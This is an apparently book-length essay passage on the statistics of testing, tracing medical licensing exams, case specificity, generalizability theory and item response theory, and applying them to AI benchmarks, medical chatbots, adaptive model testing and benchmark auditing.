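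According to NBME's own history, the board and the Educational Testing Service compared essays with multiple-choice questions between 1950 and 1953, and the board dropped essays from its two written parts in 1954. By the late 1950s, researchers had found that a candidate's result on the bedside examination correlated more with the examiner than with the candidate. The board dropped the bedside examination in 1961 by its own account, or in 1964 according to Tsichlis and colleagues.

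Simulations on paper took its place. The candidate read about a patient, chose a test or treatment from a list, uncovered the result, and then chose again. These problems removed the examiner's influence, but candidates who did well on one often did badly on the next. Step 3 of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which replaced the separate licensing examinations in 1992, still uses a computerised version. The candidate types orders for a simulated patient whose condition changes as simulated time passes. An older version of Step 3 had nine such cases and about 480 multiple-choice items, according to *The United States Medical Licensing Examination*.

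A different solution was to standardise the patient. In the 1960s Howard Barrows, an American neurologist, trained healthy people to act out an illness in the same way for every student. In 1975 Ronald Harden, working in Scotland, arranged such encounters into a circuit of timed stations and called it the objective structured clinical examination.

NBME made the case for adding a test of this kind to the USMLE in *An Evaluation of Clinical Skills in the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (2002). Its best evidence came from Canada, where more than 10,000 candidates had taken a 14-station examination after passing a written one. About 11% failed on the first attempt, and more than 4% never passed, even after several tries, so the written examination evidently did not test everything the stations did. NBME expected 3 to 5% of American students to fail on the first attempt and 1 to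 1.5% never to pass.

Step 2 Clinical Skills began in 2004. Each candidate saw 12 standardised patients, with 15 minutes to interview and examine each one and 10 minutes to write notes. The patients completed checklists, and trained doctors scored the notes. *Making the grade* explains that candidates had to pass the clinical encounter, communication and spoken English components separately. Unlike on the bar exam, a strong score on one component could not make up for a weak score on another.

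Students disliked the examination from the start. By 2020 American graduates paid $1,300 to register and had to travel to one of a few test centres. Nearly all of them passed, so finding one American student who would fail twice cost more than $1.1 million, by critics' estimate. That might be a fair price for keeping a dangerous doctor out of a thirty-year career, but most of those who failed once passed the next time without further preparation, which suggests that many first failures were chance errors near the pass mark. Tsichlis and colleagues also suspect that the examination was largely a test of spoken English, because an English test that later replaced it for foreign graduates had a similar pass rate, though, as with the NextGen bar examination, similar pass rates are weak evidence that two tests measure the same thing.

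The pandemic stopped the examination in March 2020. Its sponsors promised an "appreciably better" version within 12 to 18 months, then announced in January 2021 that they had no plans to bring it back (USMLE, 2021). In a podcast, two officials attributed the decision to several causes, including COVID-19, the cost and doubts about the test's value (USMLE, 2021). They had also found it hard to run an online version with reliable connections, proper supervision and equal access. American doctors can now complete the national examinations without an examiner watching them meet a patient, although they still train under supervision in hospitals.

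### Case specificity and the number of cases

The problem with the paper simulations was a general one. In 1978 Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka reported that doctors had no general diagnostic skill that carried over between problems. A doctor who was expert at diagnosing chest pain might be poor at diagnosing rashes. Medical educators call this case specificity, and *Script Concordance Tests* defines it as the finding that success on one problem is a poor predictor of success on another. Correlations between scores on different cases have typically been between 0.1 and 0.3.

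Lee Cronbach, who also helped to define construct validity, developed a way to calculate the consequences with several colleagues. Their generalizability theory, set out in full in 1972, splits a candidate's score on a case into parts:

score = overall average + candidate's general ability + easiness of the case + the candidate's particular fit with that case + leftover error.

With one attempt per case, the last two parts cannot be told apart, so analysts combine them as the person-by-case variance. Suppose that every candidate sees the same cases. An easy case then helps everyone equally and leaves their order unchanged. A candidate's particular luck with a case does change the order, but averaging over more cases reduces it. This gives

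score reliability = person variance / (person variance + person-by-case variance / number of cases).

If the person variance is 1 and the person-by-case variance is 9, one case gives a reliability of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10, which is also the expected correlation between any two cases. Ten cases give 1/(1 + 0.9) = 0.53, and 36 cases give 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.80, a common minimum for decisions with serious consequences. Reaching 0.90 would take 81 cases. At half an hour each, 36 cases would take a candidate 18 hours.

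If candidates see different cases, as they did in 1916, differences in case difficulty also count as error. With a case variance of 3, the reliability for 36 cases falls to 1/(1 + 12/36) = 0.75. Case difficulty also adds error when a board compares scores with a fixed pass mark, unless the board adjusts for it.

An intensive care medicine examination in Australia and New Zealand behaves much as the formula predicts. Candidates examine two real patients in front of two examiners. *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine of Australia* puts the reliability of this format at 0.42 and estimates that candidates would need to examine 11 patients for it to pass 0.8. Examiners accounted for only 3.5% of the variance in scores, so a third examiner would do little to improve reliability. However, the two examiners could discuss their marks before recording them, which probably made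 them look more consistent than if they had marked independently.

*Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, a Korean study, found more variance in the checklist items within cases than in the cases, and concluded that longer checklists could raise reliability. The eight cases reached a reliability of 0.70 when they averaged more than 21 items each. Lengthening checklists also costs less than hiring more actors to play patients. But similar average scores across cases don't rule out case specificity, because individual candidates can still struggle with different cases.

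Reliability also depends on what the score is supposed to cover. *Multiple tutorial-based assessments* analysed the scores of 384 first-year students over eight course units. Stable differences between students made up 10% of the variance, and the student-by-unit interaction, which the study calls case specificity, made up 36%. Yet the reliability was 0.84, because the analysis treated the eight units as fixed, so a student who was unusually good at those units deserved a higher score. If the units were a sample from a larger curriculum, the same interaction would count as error, and the published variances would allow a reliability of at most about 0.70. Both figures are valid, but a school that wants to predict how students will do in new units needs the lower one.

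### Fixed questions and wider claims in AI evaluation

NIST's report AI 800-3 makes the same distinction for models, between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and generalised accuracy on all similar questions. The electrician's paper makes the difference easy to calculate. Two models might each average 80% on 100 questions. Model A always gets the same 80 right. Model B has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, so it misses different questions from run to run.

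Model A's benchmark accuracy has no error, because every run gives 80. Its generalised accuracy still has a standard error of 4 points, because a new sample of questions could contain more that it cannot answer. Repeating the old questions would never reduce this error. Model B's standard error is 4 points for both quantities after one run, and ten runs reduce both to √(0.16/1000), or about 1.3 points. An evaluator cannot tell from a single total which of the two models they have.

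Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the full title of AI 800-3, use a generalised linear mixed model to separate such effects. In its simplest form it is

log-odds of a correct answer = capability of the model + easiness of the question.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On this scale, the model can add a system's capability to a question's easiness without producing a probability above 100%. The model is "mixed" because it estimates a fixed value for each AI system but treats the questions as random draws from a pool, with easiness varying around zero. A system with a capability of 1.4 has an 80% chance of answering a question of average difficulty correctly, and a 60% chance on one that is a unit harder. The analyst estimates generalised accuracy by averaging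 these chances over the whole spread of questions. If easiness has a standard deviation of 2, the average is about 71%, well below 80%, because the system loses more on hard questions than it can gain on easy ones.

The gain in precision comes partly from using all the tested systems to estimate each question's difficulty. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The usual standard error was too large for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the fixed questions. It was valid for generalised accuracy, which covers the wider pool, but repeated runs reduced it and the mixed model reduced it further. Some pairs of systems can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider pool, so a correct leaderboard ranking may not hold for a buyer with different questions.

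The analysis also showed that chemistry was harder for the 22 models than physics or biology, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with which questions were hard for the models. In another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about the validity of logical arguments. On the table task, the models were more consistent on each question, and the questions varied more in difficulty. The table task was therefore closer to model A, and the logic task to model B.

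An analysis with only the two terms above gains precision by assuming that the same questions are hard for every system. Case specificity and GPT-4's uneven results across legal subjects give reason to doubt that assumption. The analyst can relax it by adding a term for the match between system and question, but then needs repeated runs to tell a real mismatch from chance.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies generalizability theory to the testing of AI agents. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks. Rankings of complete agents were highly reliable (0.935 to 0.994), but rankings of the models inside them were much less reliable (0.148 to 0.841), because some models did well with one scaffold and badly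 with another. Similarly, in the old bedside examination, the mark depended more on the examiner than on the candidate.

More tasks cannot repair this. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the reliability of the model ranking approaches

model variance / (model variance + model-by-scaffold variance / number of scaffolds).

If both variances are 1 and there are two scaffolds, the ceiling is 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67, however many tasks there are. The nine benchmarks for which Hardy and colleagues list the design had only two or three scaffolds each, and unlimited extra tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks was projected to raise it much more, from 0.44 to 0.75. These estimates rest on patchy data, because most models never ran with most scaffolds, but they are consistent with fifty years of experience in medical schools,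 where adding different cases is usually a better use of testing time than spending another hour on the same case.

### Licensing scores and what happens to patients

A reliable medical exam score could still be a weak predictor of how a doctor's patients fare. Going from the score to patient outcomes is extrapolation, the third inference in Kane's chain. Medicine has better data on this step than law does because hospitals record deaths.

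In 2024 John Norcini and colleagues linked the USMLE scores of 1,765 family doctors and general internists to 196,881 hospital stays for five common diagnoses in Pennsylvania over three years. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 5% lower odds of dying in hospital and a stay about 1% shorter. If 4% of patients die, that is roughly one fewer death per 500 admissions. The examination programme presented the result as added support for the exam's validity (USMLE's *New Study*, 2023).

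In *Journal Club* (2024), Bryan Carmody, the third author of the history of Step 2 Clinical Skills, attacks the paper at length on his blog, The Sheriff of Sodium. He points out that candidates' fees paid for the study, and that nobody outside the programme can repeat it because only the programme holds the scores. The researchers also left out doctors who described themselves as hospitalists, the specialists in hospital care. Above all, he objects to crediting one doctor with an outcome that depends on emergency staff, consultants, radiologists and whoever was on call.

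This last objection is true but probably less damaging than he thinks. If the records often name the wrong doctor more or less at random, the errors should weaken a real association, not create a false one. Another of his points is harder to answer. Residency programmes, which train new doctors in hospitals, select them partly by USMLE score, so high scorers tend to get better training and jobs. Their patients might then do better even if the examination measured nothing that matters in patient care, and the study can't separate these explanations.

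Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, studied a later test, which certifies specialists in internal medicine. Their data covered nearly 7,000 new hospitalists and about half a million hospital stays by older patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores had a seven-day death rate 8% lower, in relative terms, than patients of those in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings at the end of residency had no such link with outcomes, which the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) emphasises in *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024). ABIM sells the examination and employed several of the researchers, but the result is still a reason to doubt that supervisors' judgements can replace examinations.

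The best evidence for testing clinical skills directly comes from Canada. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007) followed all 3,424 doctors who took the Canadian examination between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. They counted the patient complaints that regulators investigated and upheld for further consideration during the doctors' first 2 to 12 years of practice. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication had 1.17 more of these complaints per 100 doctors a year, a relative risk of 1.38 (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.61), as reported in Patient Care's *MDs with Poor Communication Skills Prime Targets for Patient Complaints*.

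Those two figures imply a rise from about 3.1 to 4.2 complaints per 100 doctors a year. The examination therefore identified a higher-risk group, but most low scorers would still go ten years without a complaint. Wellbery notes in *Tips from Other Journals* that multiple-choice scores were related to complaints overall, but not to those about communication or quality of care. The clinical skills test had measured something that the written paper missed. Canada nevertheless ended it in 2021, a few months after the United States ended its own.

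Like the Nevada study of lawyers, all these studies cover only people who passed. Those people had also been through medical school, so their scores were never the only evidence of their competence. Someone who passes a written exam on heart failure has almost certainly also listened to failing hearts, but we can't assume that a language model has any similar experience.

### Models on medical examination questions

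Researchers usually test models with MedQA, a collection of USMLE-style questions that Di Jin and colleagues gathered from preparation materials in 2020. Its English test set has 1,273 multiple-choice items. Human candidates have typically needed about 60% correct to pass the real examination. In December 2022 Google's Med-PaLM reached 67.6%, the first result clearly above that level. In August 2025 Shansong Wang and colleagues at Emory University reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 95.8% on MedQA and averaged 95.2% on official sample questions for the three Steps. The same month OpenEvidence, a company that sells an AI reference tool to doctors, claimed 100% on the sample questions.

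Newer models have almost no room left to improve on MedQA. A score of 95.8% on its 1,273 items has a standard error of about 0.6 points, but sampling error is no longer the main problem. Clinicians who rechecked the test for Google in 2024 judged 7.4% of its questions unfit because of missing information, wrong keys or more than one defensible answer. A score above about 93% may therefore depend partly on matching a faulty answer key. The questions may also have appeared in the models' training data.

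Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford University tested whether models reason about medical exam questions or recognise familiar answers. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), they took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician reviewed them and kept the 68 for which this was now the correct choice. A model that works out the answer from the patient's history should reject the remaining options and choose the new one.

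All six models did worse. Of the 68 questions, DeepSeek-R1 answered a net 6 fewer correctly, o3-mini 11 fewer, and Llama 3.3 70B 26 fewer, a fall of 38 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, which may be why their scores fell less. The large drops suggest that a MedQA score measures something besides clinical reasoning.

But the experiment lacked a human comparison. People also find questions with such options harder, and guides for writing medical test items advise against them. Normally, a candidate asked for the most likely diagnosis picks the best of the available choices. When "none of the other answers" is one of the choices, the candidate instead has to decide whether the best remaining one is good enough. Doctors might have lost 10 or 20 points on the same questions. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025,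 and the smaller losses of the two reasoning models suggest that newer ones would lose less. Bedi's method is still worth repeating, ideally with a group of doctors taking both versions of the test.

### Models with users and patients

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested how well people could use language models' medical knowledge. They recruited 1,298 members of the British public and gave them medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

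When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming conditions. Neither MedQA scores nor tests in which another language model played the patient had predicted these failures.

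The conversations explain part of the gap. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out important information. Often, a model mentioned a relevant condition but the user didn't pick it out from the other suggestions. The models' advice could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

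The participants were healthy people reading from a script, and someone with a real headache might describe it more or less fully. Because of case specificity, the study's 1,298 participants provide a precise average for its ten scenarios but much less evidence about the thousands of other reasons people consult a doctor. The three models were already old when the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. A stronger model could ask better questions and give one clear recommendation, but only a new trial with real users, not a higher MedQA score, would show how much of the gap that closes.

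AI has done much better in simulated consultations. Tao Tu and colleagues at Google, writing in *Nature* in 2025, compared AMIE, a system trained to take medical histories, with 20 primary care doctors. Trained actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted both AMIE and a doctor by text chat, without knowing which one they were talking to. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. Specialist doctors rated its consultations higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated them higher on 25 of 26.

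The design favoured AMIE in one respect, since doctors rarely meet new patients by typing. It also used standardised patients, whereas the Oxford trial used members of the public. Standardised patients, Barrows's invention, are actors who know the case and supply each fact when asked, which makes the encounter fair to every candidate. But this also removes the confusion and omissions that defeated the Oxford participants, so a system could excel with standardised patients and still fail with the public. AMIE had at least been trained to ask questions, unlike the three general-purpose chatbots in the Oxford trial.

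Having a doctor use the model does not automatically solve the problem. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors up to six written cases each and let half of them use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it. The doctors seem to have made little use of GPT-4's ability. However, the study used only six cases, so GPT-4's advantage could be much larger or smaller on another set.

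Evidence from real clinics is more encouraging, though it does not settle whether patients' health improves. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health reported on 39,849 visits to 15 of Penda's clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool built on GPT-4o that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI supplied the model and helped write the study, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Among patients the clinics later contacted, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so it would take a very large trial to show that even a useful tool improves their health.

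## Adaptive admissions tests and the statistics of item difficulty

Candidates in the old bedside examinations drew different patients, which made their marks hard to compare. Admissions tests have the same problem on a much larger scale. Applicants take the SAT for American colleges and the GRE for graduate schools on many dates a year. Candidates talk about the questions afterwards, so the next date needs a new paper, and nobody can write two papers of exactly equal difficulty. Psychometricians solved most of this problem by measuring the difficulty of each item, which also let them give every candidate a different test. AI researchers have borrowed both ideas.

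### How shared items put two papers on one scale

Until 1941 the College Board scaled each SAT to the people who took it, so every sitting averaged 500, however strong or weak the group. Colleges therefore could not fairly compare applicants who had taken the test on different dates. The Board then fixed the scale to the candidates of April 1941 and linked later tests to that scale. By the early 1990s the average verbal score had fallen to about 425, a decline the old system would have hidden by keeping the average at 500.

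Equating puts scores from different versions of a test on one scale, usually with the help of shared questions called anchor items. Suppose that spring candidates average 60 points on paper X and autumn candidates average 60 on paper Y. The papers may be equally hard, or the autumn group may be stronger and paper Y harder. Both groups answer the same 20 anchor items, on which the spring group averages 12 and the autumn group 14, with a standard deviation of 4. The autumn group is therefore half a standard deviation stronger. If scores on paper X have a standard deviation of 14, the autumn group would have averaged 60 + 0.5 × 14 = 67 on it, so a score of 60 on paper Y is equivalent to 67 on paper X.

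The calculation assumes that the anchor items were equally hard for both groups. If a coaching school had shown those items to the autumn candidates, that group would look stronger than it was, and equating would raise the score of everyone who took paper Y. For decades the SAT included such items in an unscored section that candidates could not tell from the scored sections.

AI evaluators can also compare two benchmarks by giving both to the same models. If 100 models answer both, a difference in their average scores must come from the benchmarks. Psychometricians call this common-person linking. It is awkward with people, who get tired and learn from the first test.

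### The three-parameter model

Equating of this kind works on whole papers. Item response theory goes down to the single item, with statistical models that give the chance of a correct answer from a test-taker's ability and the item's properties. The version with three item parameters is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

- P is the probability of a correct answer, and exp is the exponential function.
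- θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability. Analysts usually set the scale so that the group they used to fit the model averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- a is its discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises for test-takers whose ability is near b.
- c is the floor, the chance that a very weak test-taker gets the item right anyway. For a four-option question it is often about 0.25.

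Take an item with a = 1.5, b = 0.5 and c = 0.25. An average candidate has θ = 0, so

P = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(0.75)) = 0.25 + 0.75/3.117 = 0.49.

For a candidate one standard deviation above average, θ = 1 and

P = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(−0.75)) = 0.25 + 0.75/1.472 = 0.76.

If c is 0 and a is 1 for every item, only ability and difficulty remain. This is the Rasch model, which has the same form as the simplest regression in NIST's report on generalised accuracy. If c is 0 but a varies between items, the result is the two-parameter model.

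Nobody observes θ, a, b or c directly. The analyst starts with a table of who answered which item correctly, and a computer searches for the values that make the table most probable. This step, called calibration, needs many test-takers. Once the item values are known, the analyst can estimate a new test-taker's ability from a handful of answers, and two new test-takers need not answer the same items.

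### An adaptive test, step by step

An item provides little information about a candidate who is almost certain to get it right or almost certain to get it wrong. Psychometricians quantify this with Fisher information, which for an item without guessing is a²P(1 − P), where P is the candidate's probability of answering correctly and a is how sharply that probability rises with ability. Fisher information is largest when the item's difficulty equals the candidate's ability. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all items.

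An adaptive test uses this quantity to choose questions. If every item has a = 1.5 and there is no guessing, the test might go as follows.

1. The program assumes that the candidate comes from a population with average ability 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. It picks the most informative item for θ = 0, which has b = 0 and an information value of 0.56. An item with b = 2 would offer only 0.10.
3. The candidate answers correctly. The program combines this answer with its starting assumption, and the estimate rises to about 0.53. The uncertainty falls from 1 to 0.85.
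4. The next item has a difficulty of about 0.5. The candidate gets it wrong, the estimate drops to 0.12 and the uncertainty falls to 0.73.
5. The program repeats this until the standard error reaches a set target. A target of 0.3 requires total information of 1/0.3² = 11.1, or about 20 well-matched items. With items two units too hard, it would take about 110.

In 1993 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, introduced a version of the test that adapted after every question. A year later the coaching company Kaplan sent employees to take it and memorise the questions, which showed how quickly outsiders could reconstruct a small pool of items. Test builders now limit how often each item appears. The current GRE and SAT adapt only between sections, so a candidate's results in one section determine the difficulty of the next.

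Adaptive testing moderately reduces the number of items needed to test people. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) cites an adaptive reading test that reached a score reliability of 0.9 with 75 items, whereas random selection needed 125.

### The case for testing models this way

*Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for importing these methods. Two of the team work at ETS. They want evaluation to be "ability-oriented" instead of counting successes on particular tasks. GPT-4o got 85.7% on the medical benchmark MedQA, but that score doesn't show whether its errors came from ignorance, momentary lapses or bad questions. In their view, a model's ability stays fixed during a short test in which it learns nothing, even though its answers vary with small changes in wording,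 much as a tired student's do. Item response theory estimates that ability and how uncertain the estimate is.

Zhuang and colleagues also point to the cost of testing. Running one model on all of HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, takes more than 4,000 hours of processor time or about $10,000 in fees. A test of a medical chatbot would need 67,500 cases to cover every combination of up to three out of 20 diseases, five age groups and ten difficulty levels. They argue that abilities are related and cases can be ordered by difficulty, so a system that keeps failing hard cases need not attempt harder ones. A common scale would also help a buyer compare the results when a system scores 20% on one medical benchmark and 99% on another.

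Some benefits of adaptive testing matter less for models than for people, because a model can answer 5,000 multiple-choice questions overnight without getting tired. Evaluators must also pay to calibrate the item bank, by running many models on all of it, before the shorter test saves any money. Adaptive testing is most useful when evaluators use the same bank repeatedly or when each item is expensive.

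In 2024 Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues released tinyBenchmarks, an early attempt to shorten tests for models. It gives every model the same small set of questions, so it is not adaptive. The team fitted an item response model to existing results, grouped items with similar results across models, and took a representative from each group. With 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU, they could estimate a model's full score to within about 2 percentage points on average.

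Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, made item selection adaptive. They calibrated six benchmarks with the two-parameter model on 102 language models, then followed six other models through training, testing between 61 and 94 saved versions of each. The most informative items changed from very easy to very hard as a model improved. With the same number of items, about 100 per benchmark, Fluid's scores varied between saved versions only a fifth as much as those from tinyBenchmarks. Its scores on one benchmark predicted a model's rank on a related one to within 8.7 places on average, compared with 9.8 for tinyBenchmarks. The gain was mostly in steadiness, which helps a developer tell whether the last week of training improved the model.

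*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, which uses the three-parameter model and a calibration set of more than 3,000 models. ATLAS picks each item at random from the five most informative. It gives at least 30 items, then stops when the standard error is low enough or when it reaches 500. Li and colleagues claim that this shortens tests by up to 90%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, ATLAS used 41 of 5,600 items to estimate a model's ability with an average error of 0.157.

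Converted back into percentage points of the full benchmark score, the average errors at the strictest setting look like this:

| Benchmark | 100 random items | tinyBenchmarks | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 4.9 | 5.0 (100 items) | 4.8 (70 items) |
| TruthfulQA | 2.1 | 2.5 (97 items) | 2.3 (48 items) |
| HellaSwag | 2.4 | 1.9 (97 items) | 2.0 (41 items) |

Most of the saving comes from using a sample of the questions instead of the full set. A hundred random questions estimate the full score about as well as ATLAS does, so adaptive selection itself saves between 30% and 59% of the items, which is close to the saving on the reading test for people. ATLAS has a clearer lead when Li and colleagues measure error in estimated ability (0.157 against 0.240 on HellaSwag), but its own statistical model defines that scale. Truong and colleagues reached 95% reliability on AIR-Bench, a safety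 benchmark, with 31 adaptive items out of 4,985. They tested random selection only up to 50 items, so their comparison doesn't show how many random items would give the same reliability.

Li and colleagues also found that the statistical model inside tinyBenchmarks fits the data very badly, because it estimates up to 15 abilities from only 395 AI models. Yet its predictions in the table are about as good as those from ATLAS. A badly fitting model can still predict a total score, but its estimates of the separate abilities deserve little trust.

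Ability estimates can reorder a leaderboard. Two models each got 83.3% on WinoGrande, but ATLAS estimated their abilities at 1.2 and 0.6 because the first had done better on hard items that separate models sharply. This difference depends on the formula, since the Rasch model would give them equal abilities for the same total on the same items. Li and colleagues report that 23 to 31% of models moved by more than ten places, but ten places is only about a third of 1% of a list of over 3,000. Their comparison of related benchmarks is better evidence. Rankings on college and high-school chemistry agreed much more closely when based on ability (a correlation of 0.90) than on raw scores (0.44).

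### Finding faulty items

Item statistics may be more useful for checking a benchmark than for shortening it. If strong models do worse on a question than weak ones, the question has negative discrimination, and its answer key is worth rechecking. In 2021, Pedro Rodriguez and colleagues inspected 60 items from SQuAD, a reading test. According to Zhuang and colleagues, the item with the most negative discrimination asked why demand for rentals had decreased, and the keyed answer was that demand for better housing had increased.

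*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) adds a fourth parameter, d, which is a ceiling on the chance that even an extremely strong model matches the answer key. Land and Bikel fit each item once with the ceiling at 1 and once with it at 0. If the second version fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the key. They applied this method to 114 models and seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled. For one item, the keyed answer claimed that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan.

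The 95% figure should be treated with some caution, because GPT-5.4 decided which items were mislabelled after weighing the judgements of several strong models. Strong models therefore helped both to flag items and to confirm the flags, so if they share a mistake, the method could mark a correct key as wrong. Counting how many of the ten best models disagree with the key did nearly as well, at 91.5%. Both methods are good for choosing which items a human expert should review first.

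*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) notes that when top scores are close, one or two bad items can decide the order of the leading models. Truong and colleagues report a larger change on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test in which about 8.8% of items had faults such as marking "$7.00" wrong and "$7" right. On the revised test, DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth of eleven models to second, with its score rising from 80.9% to 94.6%. Removing the faulty items cannot explain the whole increase, because even if DeepSeek-R1 had failed every one of them, its score would have risen only to 80.9/0.912, or 88.7%. Some answers must also have been regraded, or the two scores come from different conditions.

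Published item-level results can also reveal that a task measures the wrong thing. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives an example from bAbI, a set of small logic puzzles. One task, meant to measure deduction, asks which animal a character is afraid of. When the researchers grouped its items by which models got them right, nearly all the items with the answer "wolf" fell into one group, and all those with "sheep" into another. So the task partly measured which animal each model tended to name.

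Evaluators might object that publishing so much is extra work. The paper argues that the responses already exist once an evaluation has run, so evaluators only have to format and upload them. To limit leaks, it suggests holding some items back, checking who gets access, or waiting for a fixed period before release. There is a similar compromise in human testing, where a 1979 New York law requires admissions-test companies to publish many of the questions that count towards scores but lets them keep unscored anchor items secret.

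### One scale for many benchmarks

Even a benchmark with perfect items becomes useless once the best models answer nearly all of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses item response theory to connect old benchmarks to new ones. Its Epoch Capabilities Index treats a whole benchmark as if it were one item, with a difficulty and a slope, and the percentage score takes the place of the probability:

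expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Few models have taken all of them, so the index relies on models that have taken several. Suppose that model A scores 80% on an easy benchmark, model B scores 50% on a hard one, and model C takes both, scoring 80% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. Both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. C's 80% puts it about 14 points above the difficulty of the easy benchmark, because ln(4)/0.1 = 13.9, and its 20% puts it about 14 points below the difficulty of the hard benchmark. B's 50% puts it level with the difficulty of the hard benchmark, so B is about 14 points ahead of C. A is level with C because they have the same score on the easy benchmark. B is therefore about 14 points ahead of A, although they have no benchmark in common.

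The comparison depends on model C. If C's developer had trained it especially for the hard benchmark's subject, that benchmark would seem easier than it is, and B would be rated too low. With more shared models, such peculiarities should partly cancel out.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organisation fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once and attaches a 90% interval to each result. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near 0% or 100% contain little information. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty but different slopes. Going from a score of 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

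Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the candidates of 1941 fixed the SAT's. It has no maximum. Under the formula, a ten-point gain is the same shift in log-odds anywhere on the scale, but not necessarily the same gain in usefulness.

Ho, Denain and colleagues described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The gaps are not random, because Epoch AI gives priority to testing the strongest models, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Smaller models therefore have patchier coverage and presumably less certain scores.

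### Human task time as a measure of difficulty

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, has a scale with more familiar units. It measures how long skilled people take to do software and research tasks, lets AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for each agent:

log-odds of success = β(log₂ h − log₂ t).

Here t is the human time for the task and β is the steepness of the curve. The agent's "time horizon", h, is the task length at which its estimated chance of success is 50%. Because the logarithm is to base 2, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by β. This is close to the two-parameter model, with the logarithm of h as ability and the logarithm of t as difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by timing people, so adding or removing an AI model doesn't change it. This method assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

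The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 80%. In November 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These horizons are 3.4 doublings of task length apart, and 80% corresponds to log-odds of ln(4) = 1.39, so β, the slope per doubling, is about 0.4. Because the curve is this shallow, halving a task's length raises the chance of success only slightly. The estimated success rate for a one-minute task would be about 96%.

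An employer who needs work done correctly four times out of five should therefore look at the 80% horizon of 27 minutes. But this horizon is still an average over tasks, so it doesn't show whether the agent fails the same tasks every time.

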